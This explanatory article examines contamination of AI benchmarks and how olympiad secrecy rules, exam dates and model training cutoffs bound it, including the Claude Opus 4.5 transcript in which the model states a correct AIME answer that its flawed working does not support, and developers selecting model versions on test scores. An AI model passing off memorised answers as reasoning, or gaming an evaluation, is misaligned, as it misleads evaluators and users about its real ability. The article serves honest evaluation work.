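# Olympiad secrecy and delayed publication as a check on contamination in AI models

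## What contamination is and why competition problems are used to test AI models

Contamination is the presence of test problems, their answers or close variants in the data used to train or tune an AI model. A model trained on a problem can answer it from memory, so a high score may not reflect skill. Mathematics competitions offer a partial remedy because their organisers keep each paper secret until the exam and publish it soon afterwards. Anyone can then check whether a model predates the exam.

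The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for US high-school students, took place in February 2025. A year later, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 99.79% on the paper, averaged over five runs without tools. The model's training data included public web pages up to May 2025, three months after the exam. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that it had "some concerns that contamination may have inflated this score".

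Anthropic had described the trouble in more detail in the system card for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which included the model's response to one problem from the 2025 paper. In that problem, a subset of the divisors of 2025 is chosen at random, and contestants must find the probability that its least common multiple is 2025. They write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submit m + n. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², there are 15 divisors and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if it contains a multiple of 3⁴ and a multiple of 5², and inclusion–exclusion gives 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 such subsets. The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

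Opus 4.5 reached 27,904, then subtracted one for the empty set, which the formula had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237.

Anthropic read this as a sign of memorisation. Written working is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so one transcript proves little. But when Anthropic searched the training data, it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers that its filters had missed. Nobody can say how much this material raised the score. Strong models can solve most of the paper unaided. In *MathArena*, a project that runs models on new competitions, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured 81.7% on it for o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, before the exam took place. The gap between that figure and 99.79% reflects a mixture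 of better mathematics and better recall, in unknown proportions.

### Forms of contamination

The plainest form is a verbatim copy of the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, a survey, express it as a condition on two sets, the training data and the test data: some item $d$ belongs to both. For a reworded copy they relax the condition:

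$$\exists d \ \text{ such that } \ F(d) \in D_{\text{train}} \ \text{ and } \ d \in D_{\text{test}}$$

Here $F$ is a change that keeps the meaning, such as new punctuation, a swap of synonyms or a paraphrase. Chen and colleagues count this case as contamination, though they note that this is debated because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed. Counting it seems right for mathematics, because renaming variables or translating a problem into Chinese changes neither the answer nor the method.

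Rewording also makes it hard for developers to clean their training data. Anthropic ran three filters for Opus 4.5. The first removed any document that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. The second split documents and tests into overlapping runs of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed a document if more than 40% of its runs matched a test. The third looked for canary strings, odd sequences of characters that some test writers include so that developers can find the test and leave it out. A forum thread about a single AIME problem has too few pairs for the first filter to remove it. A translation can pass the second because it shares few runs of 20 tokens with the original, if any. The third works only if somebody has added a canary string, so Anthropic asked people who write public tests and people who publish model responses to include them.

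An answer can leak without its solution. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that has seen a list of thirty integers can get full marks if it can match each one to its problem. The divisor transcript looks like this kind of leak, because its answer is correct but its method is flawed. A worked solution also supplies the method, and it is the only kind of leak that helps much in a contest that asks for proofs.

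Contamination can also happen without any exam text entering the training data. Balunovic and colleagues include the use of test scores to choose settings or to pick between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with an 80% chance of solving any given problem on a 30-problem exam, and suppose their successes are independent. Each version would average 24 correct answers, but the best of the ten would average about 27, so a developer who reports only the best score gains about three problems through selection alone. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, but it grows with each further round of selection on the same exam.

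A new exam may also contain problems that have near-duplicates, which are older public problems so similar that knowing them gives away the answer or the method. These can be in a model's training data before the exam exists. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found eight AIME problems online in a similar form. One of them is the divisor problem, which resembles a question on the site Mathematics Stack Exchange about counting sets with the same least common multiple. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results.

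A model can be familiar with a type of problem without having seen the problems on the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a model that has seen three school-level word problems with one that has seen ten thousand. Solving the next one may take real reasoning in the first case and little more than pattern completion in the second. The guide calls this "task contamination" and treats it as less severe than exposure to the test items themselves or their near-duplicates. Only such exposure counts as contamination here. Human contestants practise on old papers too, and working through decades of past AIMEs does not show a model this year's problems. However, a high score on a new paper can reflect heavy practice on a narrow style, even without contamination.

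### How a paper gets into a model, and when

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, developers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each token from the ones before. If someone posts an exam with solutions on a forum and a crawler collects the page, the exam and its solutions become part of the text the model is trained to predict.

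The next stage, post-training, includes teaching the model to behave as an assistant and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program compares its final answers with a key, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to favour whatever produced the correct ones. Old competition problems suit this because they already have answer keys, and they can pass through several datasets before they are used in training. *Seirênes* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, traces part of its training pool through two other datasets to NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection with subsets derived from the AIME and its qualifying round. *Seirênes* says only that the 2024 AIME "may overlap" with such collections.

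They also report that their starting model solved only 10.2% of the 2024 AIME before any reinforcement learning, although the exam was older than the model. So a model does not always retain a usable memory of an exam that was available for training. This is some reassurance about pretraining, at least for a small model, but it doesn't show what a model retains after many rewarded attempts at the same problem.

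Outsiders can summarise this history with two dates. The training cutoff is the date after which, by the developer's account, no new text entered the training data. The release date is the day the model became available to outside users. The gap between them can be long because post-training and testing take time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about nine months after the model's web data ended. The gap was only about two months for Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026.

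A stated cutoff also may not cover all of a model's training data. The Opus 4.6 card gives the date "May 2025" for public information from the internet, but no date for material from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself. Outsiders can rarely check the data because many developers don't disclose it, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Why evaluators use competitions

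A fixed public test becomes less reliable the longer it stays on the web. One alternative is to commission new problems and keep them private, as the makers of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have done. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify results on a private test, that its owners can give some companies access and refuse others, and that good problems are expensive (Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool). Competitions supply new problems every year at no cost to the evaluator. The organisers have already checked these problems for originality, and the problems are hard enough to distinguish between strong students.

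Competition problems also come with human results. On the 2025 AIME, the top 1% of participants scored 84.4%, while GPT-5, the best model in Balunovic and colleagues' table, scored 95.0%. Olympiad results can be more detailed. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026 lists each contestant's points on each problem. For example, the team in second place lost no points on problems 1 and 4 but lost 14 on problem 2 and 15 on problem 3. An evaluator can therefore check whether the problems that are hard for people are also hard for a model.

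Five contests recur in the literature.

| Contest | Who takes part | Month | Problems | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | US high-school students who did well in a qualifying round | February | 30, in two alternative papers of 15 | Final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HMMT (Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) | High-school students | February | 30 in the 2025 test set | Final answer, a number or expression |
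| USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) | US high-school students, by invitation | March | 6 | Proof |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | National teams of up to six | July | 6 | Proof, 7 points per problem |
| Putnam | US undergraduates | December | 12 | Proof |

The number of HMMT problems in a test set depends on which ones the evaluator keeps. The 2026 set has 33 problems because its compilers left out questions that require a proof or a construction, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the set as a test. The AIME, the USAMO and the IMO are successive stages. The Mathematical Association of America runs the first two, and on its page *USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) Winners* it describes the USAMO as an invite-only, proof-based contest for students who have excelled in the earlier rounds. The US team for the IMO is selected through the same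 series.

The last column of the table matters most for contamination. The AIME and HMMT are final-answer competitions, so a program can mark them in seconds, and a correct number earns full credit no matter how the model got it. The USAMO, the IMO and the Putnam are proof competitions, in which markers read a written argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated models on that year's USAMO because final-answer tests had not settled whether models could reason rigorously. A leaked answer is nearly useless in a proof competition, but proofs take more work to mark. Competitions do not usually publish their marking schemes, so Balunovic and colleagues had experts write one for each problem and had two judges grade every solution.

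These competition papers are all short, which limits what we can infer from a score. Balunovic and colleagues gave GPT-5 four attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and reported a score of 95.0%, plus or minus 3.9 points. Their formula for the margin treats the 120 answers as independent trials, but four attempts at the same problem are not independent. The margin is therefore a better measure of how much the score would vary if the model retried the same problems than of how much it would vary on a different paper.

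Competition problems are also becoming too easy for the best models. By autumn 2026, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had retired every competition test on the MathArena platform, citing saturation (the best models now solve nearly everything) and contamination. They replaced the tests with questions from new research papers, which they renew monthly or quarterly. Other researchers still use competition exams, particularly for smaller models, and rely on the exam dates to limit the risk of contamination. *Seirênes* reports gains on the 2026 AIME and HMMT and argues that memorisation is unlikely because both exams took place after the release of the models it started from. *USA* makes a weaker claim about the same HMMT exam, that a recent exam "can reduce contamination risk" for models whose training data is older.

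Developers often report results for models released after the exam. The 2026 IMO took place on 15 and 16 July, about two months after the stated training cutoff of Claude Opus 5 and eight days before its release. Anthropic ran the model without tools and reported 42 points out of 42, with 29 needed for a gold medal. Human experts gave full marks to one solution for each problem. If the cutoff is accurate and covers all the training data, the model had not seen the problems. But the problems were public before the model was released, and outsiders must rely on the company's account of what happened in between. Balunovic and colleagues mark such cases with a warning sign on their leaderboard. Can the dates of an exam and its publication show that a model had not seen a problem, and how much of that evidence remains when the model was released after the exam?

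## How competition bodies keep problems secret and when they publish them

The date of an exam is good evidence against contamination only if nobody outside the organisers' circle could read the problems earlier. Competition bodies try to ensure this with embargoes, periods in which people who know a problem may not disclose it. To keep the contest fair, the rules require coaches, committee members and contestants to keep the problems secret until no contestant can benefit from hearing them. None of the bodies discussed here wrote its rules to keep text out of AI training data. The rules apply only to people who take part in the contest, so they do not restrict an outsider who runs a web crawler. Once an embargo ends, organisers usually want the problems to circulate, because students learn from old papers.

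### An IMO problem from proposal to archive

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) cover a problem from its first proposal to the end of its embargo, and annual regulations add each year's dates. Every participating country except the host can propose up to six problems, with solutions. The deadline for the 2026 IMO in Shanghai was 17 April. Only the leader of a national team may submit proposals, through a secure procedure. Clause 4.2 requires the problems to be new, which rules out any already used in or suggested for another mathematics competition. The leader must also keep the proposals secret, and the regulations set no end date for this duty.

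A committee in the host country then chooses a shortlist of problems for the IMO jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair. The jury picks the six exam problems from this shortlist. In 2026 the leaders received the shortlist on 10 July, the day they arrived, and the contestants sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July. The jury therefore had about five days to choose the problems, settle the official wording, approve the translations and agree on the marking schemes.

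Under clause 2.10, leaders must also tell the jury if they, their team or anyone who helped to prepare the team already knows a shortlisted problem. This second check on originality is probably a good one, since people who train olympiad teams have read many old problems. But it relies on the leaders' memory and honesty, and it can miss a near-duplicate in a source that none of them has read. The 2025 AIME was carefully set but still contained near-duplicates of existing problems.

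The leaders know the exam problems before the contestants do, so the organisers keep the two groups apart. Under clause 5.5, leaders may not communicate with contestants or deputy leaders from their arrival at the jury's site until the end of the second exam, except in an emergency and with the organisers' help. In Shanghai the leaders stayed at a separate site until 16 July, the day of the second exam. If a country sends no deputy leader, its leader follows the deputies' programme and does not see the shortlist or join the jury until the contest is over. Countries that sit the exam remotely do not get the shortlist either.

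Clause 5.5 also requires the jury, observers and anyone else who knows the exam problems beforehand to keep the problems and their solutions confidential until the whole contest has finished. Contestants first see problems 1 to 3 on the morning of the first exam, and the clause does not require them to keep those problems secret that evening. The first three problems can therefore become public a day before the last three. This rarely matters when developers give their training cutoffs by the month, but it is a reason to record a publication date for each problem instead of one for the exam.

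Under clause 6.6, the rest of the shortlist stays strictly confidential for much longer, until the following IMO ends, so the problems the jury passed over in July 2026 should remain secret until the summer of 2027. If somebody breaks the regulations, the jury decides on the sanction, which can include disqualifying a contestant or a whole team.

### Longlists and shortlists

The one-year embargo is much older than language models. Scholes (2002), who kept an online archive of shortlist problems, described the procedure at the start of the century. Countries' proposals formed a longlist, usually of more than a hundred problems, which the host's committee cut to a shortlist of 20 to 30. The jury chose six, leaving 14 to 24 unused each year. Organisers released these just after the next IMO, so the 2003 shortlist was due out in July 2004. Scholes explained that the delay let people use the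 problems for training in the meantime.

Organisers made the longlist widely available up to 1989. From 1990 they stopped publishing it, so that problems that had missed the shortlist stayed confidential and other competitions could use them. This was sensible because good olympiad problems take a long time to write, and publishing a longlist made about a hundred of them unusable in later competitions.

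The change makes the later problems harder to date. A longlist problem from 1988 has been available since about the time of that year's IMO. A proposal that missed the shortlist in 1995 may have appeared in a national contest years later, or never. No public list links unused proposals to the contests that later used them, so an outsider who finds an apparently new problem in a national contest cannot check whether it began as an IMO proposal or whether another country has already used it. The contest's date shows when that paper became public, but the problem itself may be older.

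### The remote IMO of 2020

In a normal year all contestants sit the IMO at the same time and place, and the organisers need only keep the leaders away from them. Because of the pandemic, contestants in 2020 sat the papers on 21 and 22 September at exam centres in the countries where they lived, so the IMO (2020) had to write an embargo that worked across time zones.

Each team could start at any time between 07:30 and 12:00 UTC and had four and a half hours for the paper. A team that began at 07:30 therefore finished at 12:00, just as the last teams were starting. Without further rules, a contestant in one country could have described all three problems to a friend who had not yet begun the exam.

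The organisers reduced the number of people who knew the problems in advance. The problem selection committee chose the six problems in place of the jury, and leaders received each paper only shortly before the exam, in time to translate it. The organisers also extended the duty of secrecy to everyone who received the problems, including contestants, until 23:59 UTC on 22 September. A contestant who finished the first paper at the earliest possible time had to keep it secret for almost 36 hours. The embargo ended about seven and a half hours after the latest possible finish on the second day, 16:30 UTC.

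The same deadline applied to the unused problems from 2019. Because the 2020 exam took place in September instead of July, those problems stayed secret for about fourteen months, and adding a year to the date of the 2019 IMO gives a release date two months too early. In 2020 the shortlist embargo ended with the exam period, whereas the General Regulations refer to the conclusion of the olympiad. In 2026 the second exam was on 16 July and the departure day was 21 July, so the two wordings would give end dates about five days apart.

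### The rules of other bodies

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has a harder task, because schools print its papers themselves. Its largest contests are the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which MAA staff say reach more than 300,000 students in over 30 countries. They include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, 25-question multiple-choice papers that students take to qualify for the AIME. Each has an A and a B version, held on different days. In 2025 these were 5 and 13 November.

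Under the MAA's current policies, a school may give the exam any time between 8 a.m. and 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the official date. The AMC 12 lasts 75 minutes, so a student who starts at 8 a.m. finishes by 9:15, more than fourteen hours before the window closes. Nobody may discuss the problems until 8 a.m. Eastern on the day after the competition period ends, and a student who posts or sends them earlier faces disqualification. The MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025) explains that the ban is necessary because schools give the exam all over the world on the same day. Supervisors collect the printed booklets and may return them from 8 a.m. the next day, and the manual suggests spending class time on the problems from then on.

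The AMC 8, for younger students, runs for about a week. The MAA's *2023 AMC8 Problems* (2023), that year's exam booklet, forbids anyone to spread the problems while students can still take part. The testing period doesn't always end on the announced date. For 2026 the MAA announced 22 to 28 January, but the coaching firm Areteem gave the dates as 22 to 30 January when it posted its own answers in *2026 AMC 8 Answer Key Released* (2026). The firm wrote that it could discuss the problems because testing was over. For an evaluator, a post like this can be better evidence of the publication date than the organiser's calendar.

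The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with two competition days. The IOI's *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024) place the longest restrictions on its scientific committee, which meets two to six months before the event. Once members have seen the tasks, they may not train contestants, and they must keep the tasks confidential until they are published at the IOI. Team leaders see the tasks shortly before each exam so that they can translate them. Until the exam begins, they may not discuss the tasks with anyone who has not seen them. The ban can end when the exam starts because the contestants are by then at their desks and cut off from outside contact.

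Official English solutions to the IOI tasks must follow within three months. A model whose training data ends in that interval could have been trained on the tasks but not the official solutions, although contestants may have posted their own. An evaluator checking what leaked therefore needs the publication dates of both the tasks and the solutions.

The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), in which students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from examples, has simpler arrangements. Under its *Regulations of the International Linguistics Olympiad* (2009, last revised in 2025), the problem committee and the jury keep the problems secret until the contests. Contestants keep their problem sheets afterwards. In a typical schedule, they sit the individual contest on the second day and the team contest on the fourth, and the jury discusses the problems with them on the fifth. Contestants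 therefore have the individual problems three days before the discussion.

| Contest | When people may discuss the problems | When papers and solutions appear | Ownership and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, exam problems | After the second exam (16 July in 2026), for those who knew them beforehand | The regulations set no date | No copyright clause in the regulations |
| IMO, unused shortlist problems | After the next year's IMO | After the next year's IMO | No copyright clause in the regulations |
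| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | 8 a.m. Eastern on the next day (6 and 14 November in 2025) | Students can get their booklets back from the same hour | MAA copyright; free for teaching, with credit |
| AIME and USAMO | 8 a.m. Eastern on the day after the competition period ends | No earlier than the end of the discussion ban | MAA runs both contests |
| IOI | Once the exam on those tasks has begun | Tasks at the IOI; official English solutions within three months | No copyright clause in the regulations |
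| IOL | After the contests | Contestants keep their sheets; the best solutions normally go on the IOL website later | The printed sheets belong to the contestants |

The date organisers announce results is a poor substitute for any of these. The MAA also runs the Putnam, which 4,335 students sat on 6 December 2025. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) is dated 27 March 2026, almost sixteen weeks after the contestants saw the problems.

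### Copyright and reuse

A competition paper remains under copyright after its embargo ends. In *2023 AMC 12 A Solutions* (2023), which carries a copyright notice, the MAA encourages teachers to share the problems and official solutions with their students, and asks them to credit each problem to its contest and year. Anyone who wants to publish, reproduce or communicate the material "for revenue-generating purposes" needs written permission. The notice does not settle whether training a commercial model on the problems counts as reproducing them for revenue, which is a question of copyright law.

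The regulations of the IMO and the IOI do not specify who owns a problem, which could in principle be its author, the country that proposed it or the host. The IOL's rule about contestants' problem sheets covers only the physical paper, and owning the paper does not include the right to copy the text on it.

These terms have done little to keep old papers off the web. Unrelated websites host copies of the MAA's solutions pamphlet and its AMC 8 booklet, and datasets such as NuminaMath collect this material. Copyright may give an organiser grounds to complain afterwards, but it is not evidence that a problem stayed out of a model's training data.

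Much of the reuse is deliberate, and some of it begins during the embargo. After an IMO, every leader has a file of hard problems, with solutions, that students at home have not seen. National teams need such problems to choose next year's contestants, so they set unused shortlist problems in training and selection tests. Selection can involve many students. In the United States, about 60 attend a summer programme where they begin the tests that determine the team of six.

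Clause 6.6 makes no exception for training, so this practice depends on the students also keeping quiet. If 50 countries each gave some of the problems to 30 candidates, 1,500 teenagers would know unreleased problems, in addition to the leaders and their observers. This secrecy is much weaker than in the five days before the exam, when a small group knows the problems and the organisers keep that group away from the contestants. Researchers who test models on these problems need to allow for this.

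After the embargo, the problems spread quickly and in many forms. Scholes's archive, just one volunteer's site, held about 459 shortlist problems and 282 solutions. The same page lists a French book from 2001 with 300 shortlist problems and their solutions, most of them from after 1982. The Canadian Mathematical Society tells contestants in its guide, *Canadian Mathematical Olympiad & Junior Olympiad*, that its public archive of past problems and solutions is the most important resource it has for them. Bradford (2026), a high-school student, describes practising on old olympiads "from the Netherlands to Indonesia" in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, an account of the olympiad community.

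A single problem can therefore exist in an official file, a book, several forum threads and a dozen translations. Deleting the official copy from training data achieves little, since the other copies have different wording and often different solutions.

### Leaks before the exam

Embargoes also fail. The best-documented cases involve the AMC, whose papers must reach many schools before exam day.

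In November 2023, somebody posted the AMC 10 A and AMC 12 A on the forum of Art of Problem Solving, a website popular with competition students. *Stuyvesant Cancels Administration of the AMC 10A and AMC 12A*, an article in the Stuyvesant Spectator, a New York high school's student newspaper, reports that the leaked questions and answers exactly matched the paper that supervisors handed out. Screenshots spread to Discord and a Chinese social media site. Nobody had confirmed the source, though rumours pointed to a supervisor. A petition asking the MAA to act went up on 4 November, four days before Stuyvesant cancelled its exam. By the definition used here, those problems were published by 4 November at the latest, regardless of the date on the paper.

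The MAA let each school decide whether to go ahead. Stuyvesant cancelled, another New York school planned to use the paper for practice, and a third gave it as a real exam. The resulting scores were hard to interpret. In a 2024 notice to families, *Updated on Jan. 25th, 2024, AMC8 Results are out*, the manager of a test site at Rutgers University reported "obvious anomalies" in the site's AMC 12 A scores and asked students to sign a statement of honour before seeing their results. In Tatler's *Scandal How Various Organizations Leaked America's Biggest Math Test*, an article in a Seattle school's newspaper, a member of staff expressed some sympathy for the MAA, which had very little time to put together another exam.

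In the autumn of 2025, sellers openly offered copies of the AMC 12 before the exam on RedNote, WeChat, Discord and Reddit, according to Javeri's *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (2026). That season's scores are consistent with widespread cheating. El Estoque, a Californian student newspaper, reports in *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026) that the score needed to reach the top 1% was 150 out of 150 on the 2025 AMC 12 A and 145.5 on the 12 B. Both were higher than any earlier cutoff. Tatler's *Losing Meaning* reports more than 250 perfect scores on a recent AMC 12 A.

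High scores alone cannot show how students got them. An easier paper or better preparation would also raise the top of the distribution, and a student with a phone could cheat without a leaked paper. A student who campaigns for stricter security told El Estoque that the middle of the distribution had hardly moved between 2018 and 2023, while the number of very high scores had grown. We would expect that pattern if a minority had the answers. It is harder to explain with an easier paper, which should help everyone. The student called the evidence suspicious but not definitive, which seems fair.

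The MAA has responded mainly by shortening the time in which a paper can leak. Schools can now print the AMC 10 and 12 booklets only one day before the exam, or two days before for large sites with permission. The MAA has also added protections against unauthorised access, tightened its checks on test sites and set up an address for reports of cheating. El Estoque describes an email in which the MAA said it had shortened the window for the USAMO and its junior version in 2024 and used staff and AI to look for anomalous scores. Critics want it to go further and hold paper-only exams at schools and trusted centres.

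Leaks like these change the date a problem became public by only days. That is small compared with the several months between many models' training cutoffs and release dates, and it matters only when a cutoff falls very close to an exam. The damage to human results may be more important, because some of the top students evaluators compare with a model may have known the answers to a leaked paper. Leaks in November can also affect who takes the AIME, and therefore who is in the human comparison group in February.

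### Canada's take-home test

Canada's Repêchage, a qualifying test for the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad, relied almost entirely on trust. Students who narrowly missed a direct invitation to the olympiad could enter by solving a set of problems, usually eight, at home over a week. The Canadian Mathematical Society ran the test from 2 to 9 February 2026. It invited 80 students, 66 of them submitted work, and 19 earned a place in the olympiad. The Society later published the problems and official solutions on its website.

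Bradford reports that the test has since ended because of concerns about cheating, and that the score needed to advance had reached 100% for the first time. The claim about a perfect score appears to be wrong. Scores did rise sharply, but the Canadian Mathematical Society gives the 2026 minimum as 81%, up from 71% in 2025, and the median as 63%, up from 55%. The withdrawal itself is more plausible, though only Bradford attributes it to concerns about cheating. The Society's guide to the olympiad describes about 50 direct invitations and up to 20 through the Repêchage, while another version of its invitation rules refers to the top 75 to 100 students from a "Competitive division" of its autumn contest. That many places would leave less need for a second-chance test.

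Bradford adds that AI has left performance on supervised tests more or less unchanged. But supervision does not always prevent students from using AI. The Logic reported that the University of Waterloo, also in Canada, cancelled the scores of a coding competition after students broke its ban on AI and other outside tools, even though students usually take that test in schools with teachers present.

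A take-home test also creates a route into training data that the older rules were not designed to address. A contestant who pastes a problem into a chatbot gives its text to an AI company before the organisers have published it, and some developers, including Anthropic, train on data from users who have opted in. There is no evidence that any Repêchage problem reached a model this way, but a search of the public web would not reveal such a leak because the problem would not have appeared on a public page.

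## What the dates of an exam and of a model can establish

An evaluator can tell from an embargo roughly when the public could first read a problem. If the developer had already finished the model by then, the model cannot have trained on the problem. But it is hard to find out when the developer finished the model.

The four dates that matter are the day of the exam, the problem's publication date, the model's training cutoff, and the model's release date. The publication date is the day the public could first read the problem, whether through an official release or a participant's post.

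Evaluators mostly use the exam date as a stand-in for the publication date, and for most contests the two are a day or so apart. The gap can be larger, because some papers leak before the exam and some organisers publish late. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thirteen science olympiad papers and recorded the month each became public. For the 2023 International Biology Olympiad, it gives August 2025. A model released in 2024 came out after that exam but before its official publication, so an evaluator who knew only the exam date would discard a test that might be clean. The test could still be contaminated, because the contestants had known the questions since the exam and could have posted them.

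The dates can fall in three orders that matter in practice.

| Order | What follows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Release, then exam | The model did not train on the exam paper | The paper did not leak, and the developer has not changed the model since its release |
| Cutoff, then exam, then release | The model did not train on the paper, if the developer's account is right | The stated cutoff covers every stage of training |
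| Publication, then cutoff | The model may have trained on the paper | Dates alone cannot clear it |

### Release before the exam

A model released before an exam takes place gives the strongest evidence against contamination, because this evidence does not rely on the developer's account of its training data. If a company releases a model in January and contestants sit a new exam in February, the exam's contents cannot have influenced the model.

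The evaluator has to test the January model itself. That is easy with frozen weights, a saved copy of a model's parameters that cannot change after release. Anyone who downloaded the copy in January can run it on the February exam or any later one. But many of the best models are available only as hosted services, where users send text to the developer's servers and get a reply. The developer can replace the model on those servers without changing its name.

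A change of version can matter a great deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME, and a revised R1 on 28 May. Balunovic and colleagues measured 70.0% on the exam for the first version and 89.2% for the second. DeepSeek's V3 model went from 25.0% to 50.0% with a revision in March. DeepSeek published the weights of all four versions and put dates in the names of the revised ones, so a careful evaluator can tell them apart. But someone who sent the problems to a service offering "DeepSeek-R1" in June, and then looked up when R1 came out, would have classed a model from after the exam as one from before it. Better training may explain the whole gain, but the revised models came out after the exam, so their dates cannot rule out exposure to it as a cause.

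Zhao and colleagues' main table has 182 scores, for fourteen models on thirteen exam papers. Counting by month, 45 of the scores come from a model older than the public version of the exam paper. These include all 28 scores on the international physics and chemistry olympiads of July 2026, since the newest model dates from May. Six models scored 29.75 out of 30 on the physics paper. Zhao and colleagues treat none of the 45 scores as proof that a model had not seen the paper, because they reached the models through a hosted service and could not establish which revision had answered or when it first became available.

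They do accept one narrower case. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, and the theory exams of that year's chemistry and physics olympiads followed on 10 and 21 July. Olympiad medallists marked the model's answers and gave it 36.71 points out of 60 in chemistry and 24.1 out of 30 in physics. The gold-medal thresholds were 36.6 and 23.4. (A caption in the same paper describes all five models in that early group as older than the competition. The text is the safer guide, since one of the five is GPT-5, which came out in August.)

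The result that contamination cannot explain is the lower one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, about seven months after the same two papers became public, scored 48.95 and 29.45 on them, as marked by an AI judge. Most of the improvement probably reflects a better model, but the dates cannot show how much. An evaluator who accepts only models released before the exam will often have to use one that its developer has already replaced.

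### An exam between the cutoff and the release

Developers often announce a new model with its score on a recent exam. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 5 and the 2026 IMO, which fell between the model's stated cutoff and its release. Outsiders cannot check such a cutoff, and several things could contaminate the result between the cutoff and the release.

First, the problems become public almost immediately. The MAA's ban on discussing an AIME paper ends the morning after the exam. Dekoninck and colleagues took the text of the 2026 AIME from the website of Art of Problem Solving, which also hosted leaked AMC papers in 2023. Balunovic and colleagues could begin some of their tests within hours of a contest's end because the problems were already available. A developer planning to release a model the following month has the same access.

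The stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, or only web pages, as with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could easily add a recent exam later, during reinforcement learning. *AIME 2026*, a documentation page for a ready-made test of AI models, points to a public dataset on the site Hugging Face with all thirty problems and their answers. The test includes a program that strips the formatting from a model's answer and compares the number with the key. Evaluators need the dataset and the program to run the exam, but a developer could also use them to train a model on it. There is no evidence that anyone has trained a major model on this dataset, but a pretraining cutoff would not rule it out.

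Some developers don't give a training data cutoff, and Zhao and colleagues could not find one for the exact models they tested. Researchers then have to use the release date instead or limit their claim to models with an early enough cutoff. *USA* does the latter when it argues that the 2025 AIME reduces the risk of contamination for models "whose training data cutoff predates the release of these problems". This is correct, but to apply it, readers still have to find each model's cutoff.

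Even if a developer doesn't train on a new exam, it may use scores on the exam to choose between candidate versions of a model. The stated training cutoff is still accurate, but the published score is partly a result of that selection.

Developers' statements still have some value as evidence. A company that deliberately gave a false cutoff would take a considerable risk, since former employees know what went into the data. Honest mistakes seem more likely. Anthropic found AIME material in its training data that three filters had missed, and a company could misjudge the age of its data in the same way. A stated cutoff therefore deserves more weight when the developer explains which stages of training it covers.

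### Publication before the cutoff

If a problem was public for some time before a model's cutoff, the dates cannot rule out that the model saw it in training. They do not show that the model memorised it either. The crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or training on it once may have left nothing useful in the model. In *Seirênes*, for example, the starting model scored low on the 2024 AIME even though the exam was public before its cutoff.

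Dates can therefore rule out contamination but cannot prove it. Evidence that a model memorised an exam has to come from the model's answers or the training data.

### Two families of Qwen models and three AIME papers

The contamination appendix of *Seirênes* shows how to apply these rules. The research team began with Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The appendix gives September 2024 as the release date of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and August 2025 for two Qwen3 models whose names end in 2507.

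| Model and release date | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, September 2024 | Exposed: public for about 7 months | Safe by date | Safe by date |
| Qwen3 2507 models, August 2025 | Exposed: public for about 18 months | Rests on the developer's word: public for about 6 months | Safe by date |

The three safe cells don't depend on any information about Alibaba's training data. Anyone can download the weights of all the models and confirm that the version tested is the one Alibaba released. The suffix 2507 suggests a date of July 2025 rather than August, but the table is the same for either month.

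The pairing of Qwen3 with the 2025 exam is harder to classify. The exam could not be in Qwen3's training data if the training cutoff was January 2025, but it could be if the cutoff was May. *Seirênes* relies on release dates and gives no cutoff in this argument, and it rightly counts the 2025 exam as a check only for Qwen2.5. Without a credible cutoff, an evaluator should treat the exam as exposed for Qwen3.

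The two cells have different labels, even though the gap between the 2024 paper and Qwen2.5 is only a month longer, because there is a known route by which the older paper could have entered the training data. The first version of NuminaMath came out in July 2024, two months before Qwen2.5, and collections of this kind may overlap with the 2024 AIME. Nobody has shown that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on those problems, but it would be unwise to rely on a cutoff here even if Alibaba had stated one.

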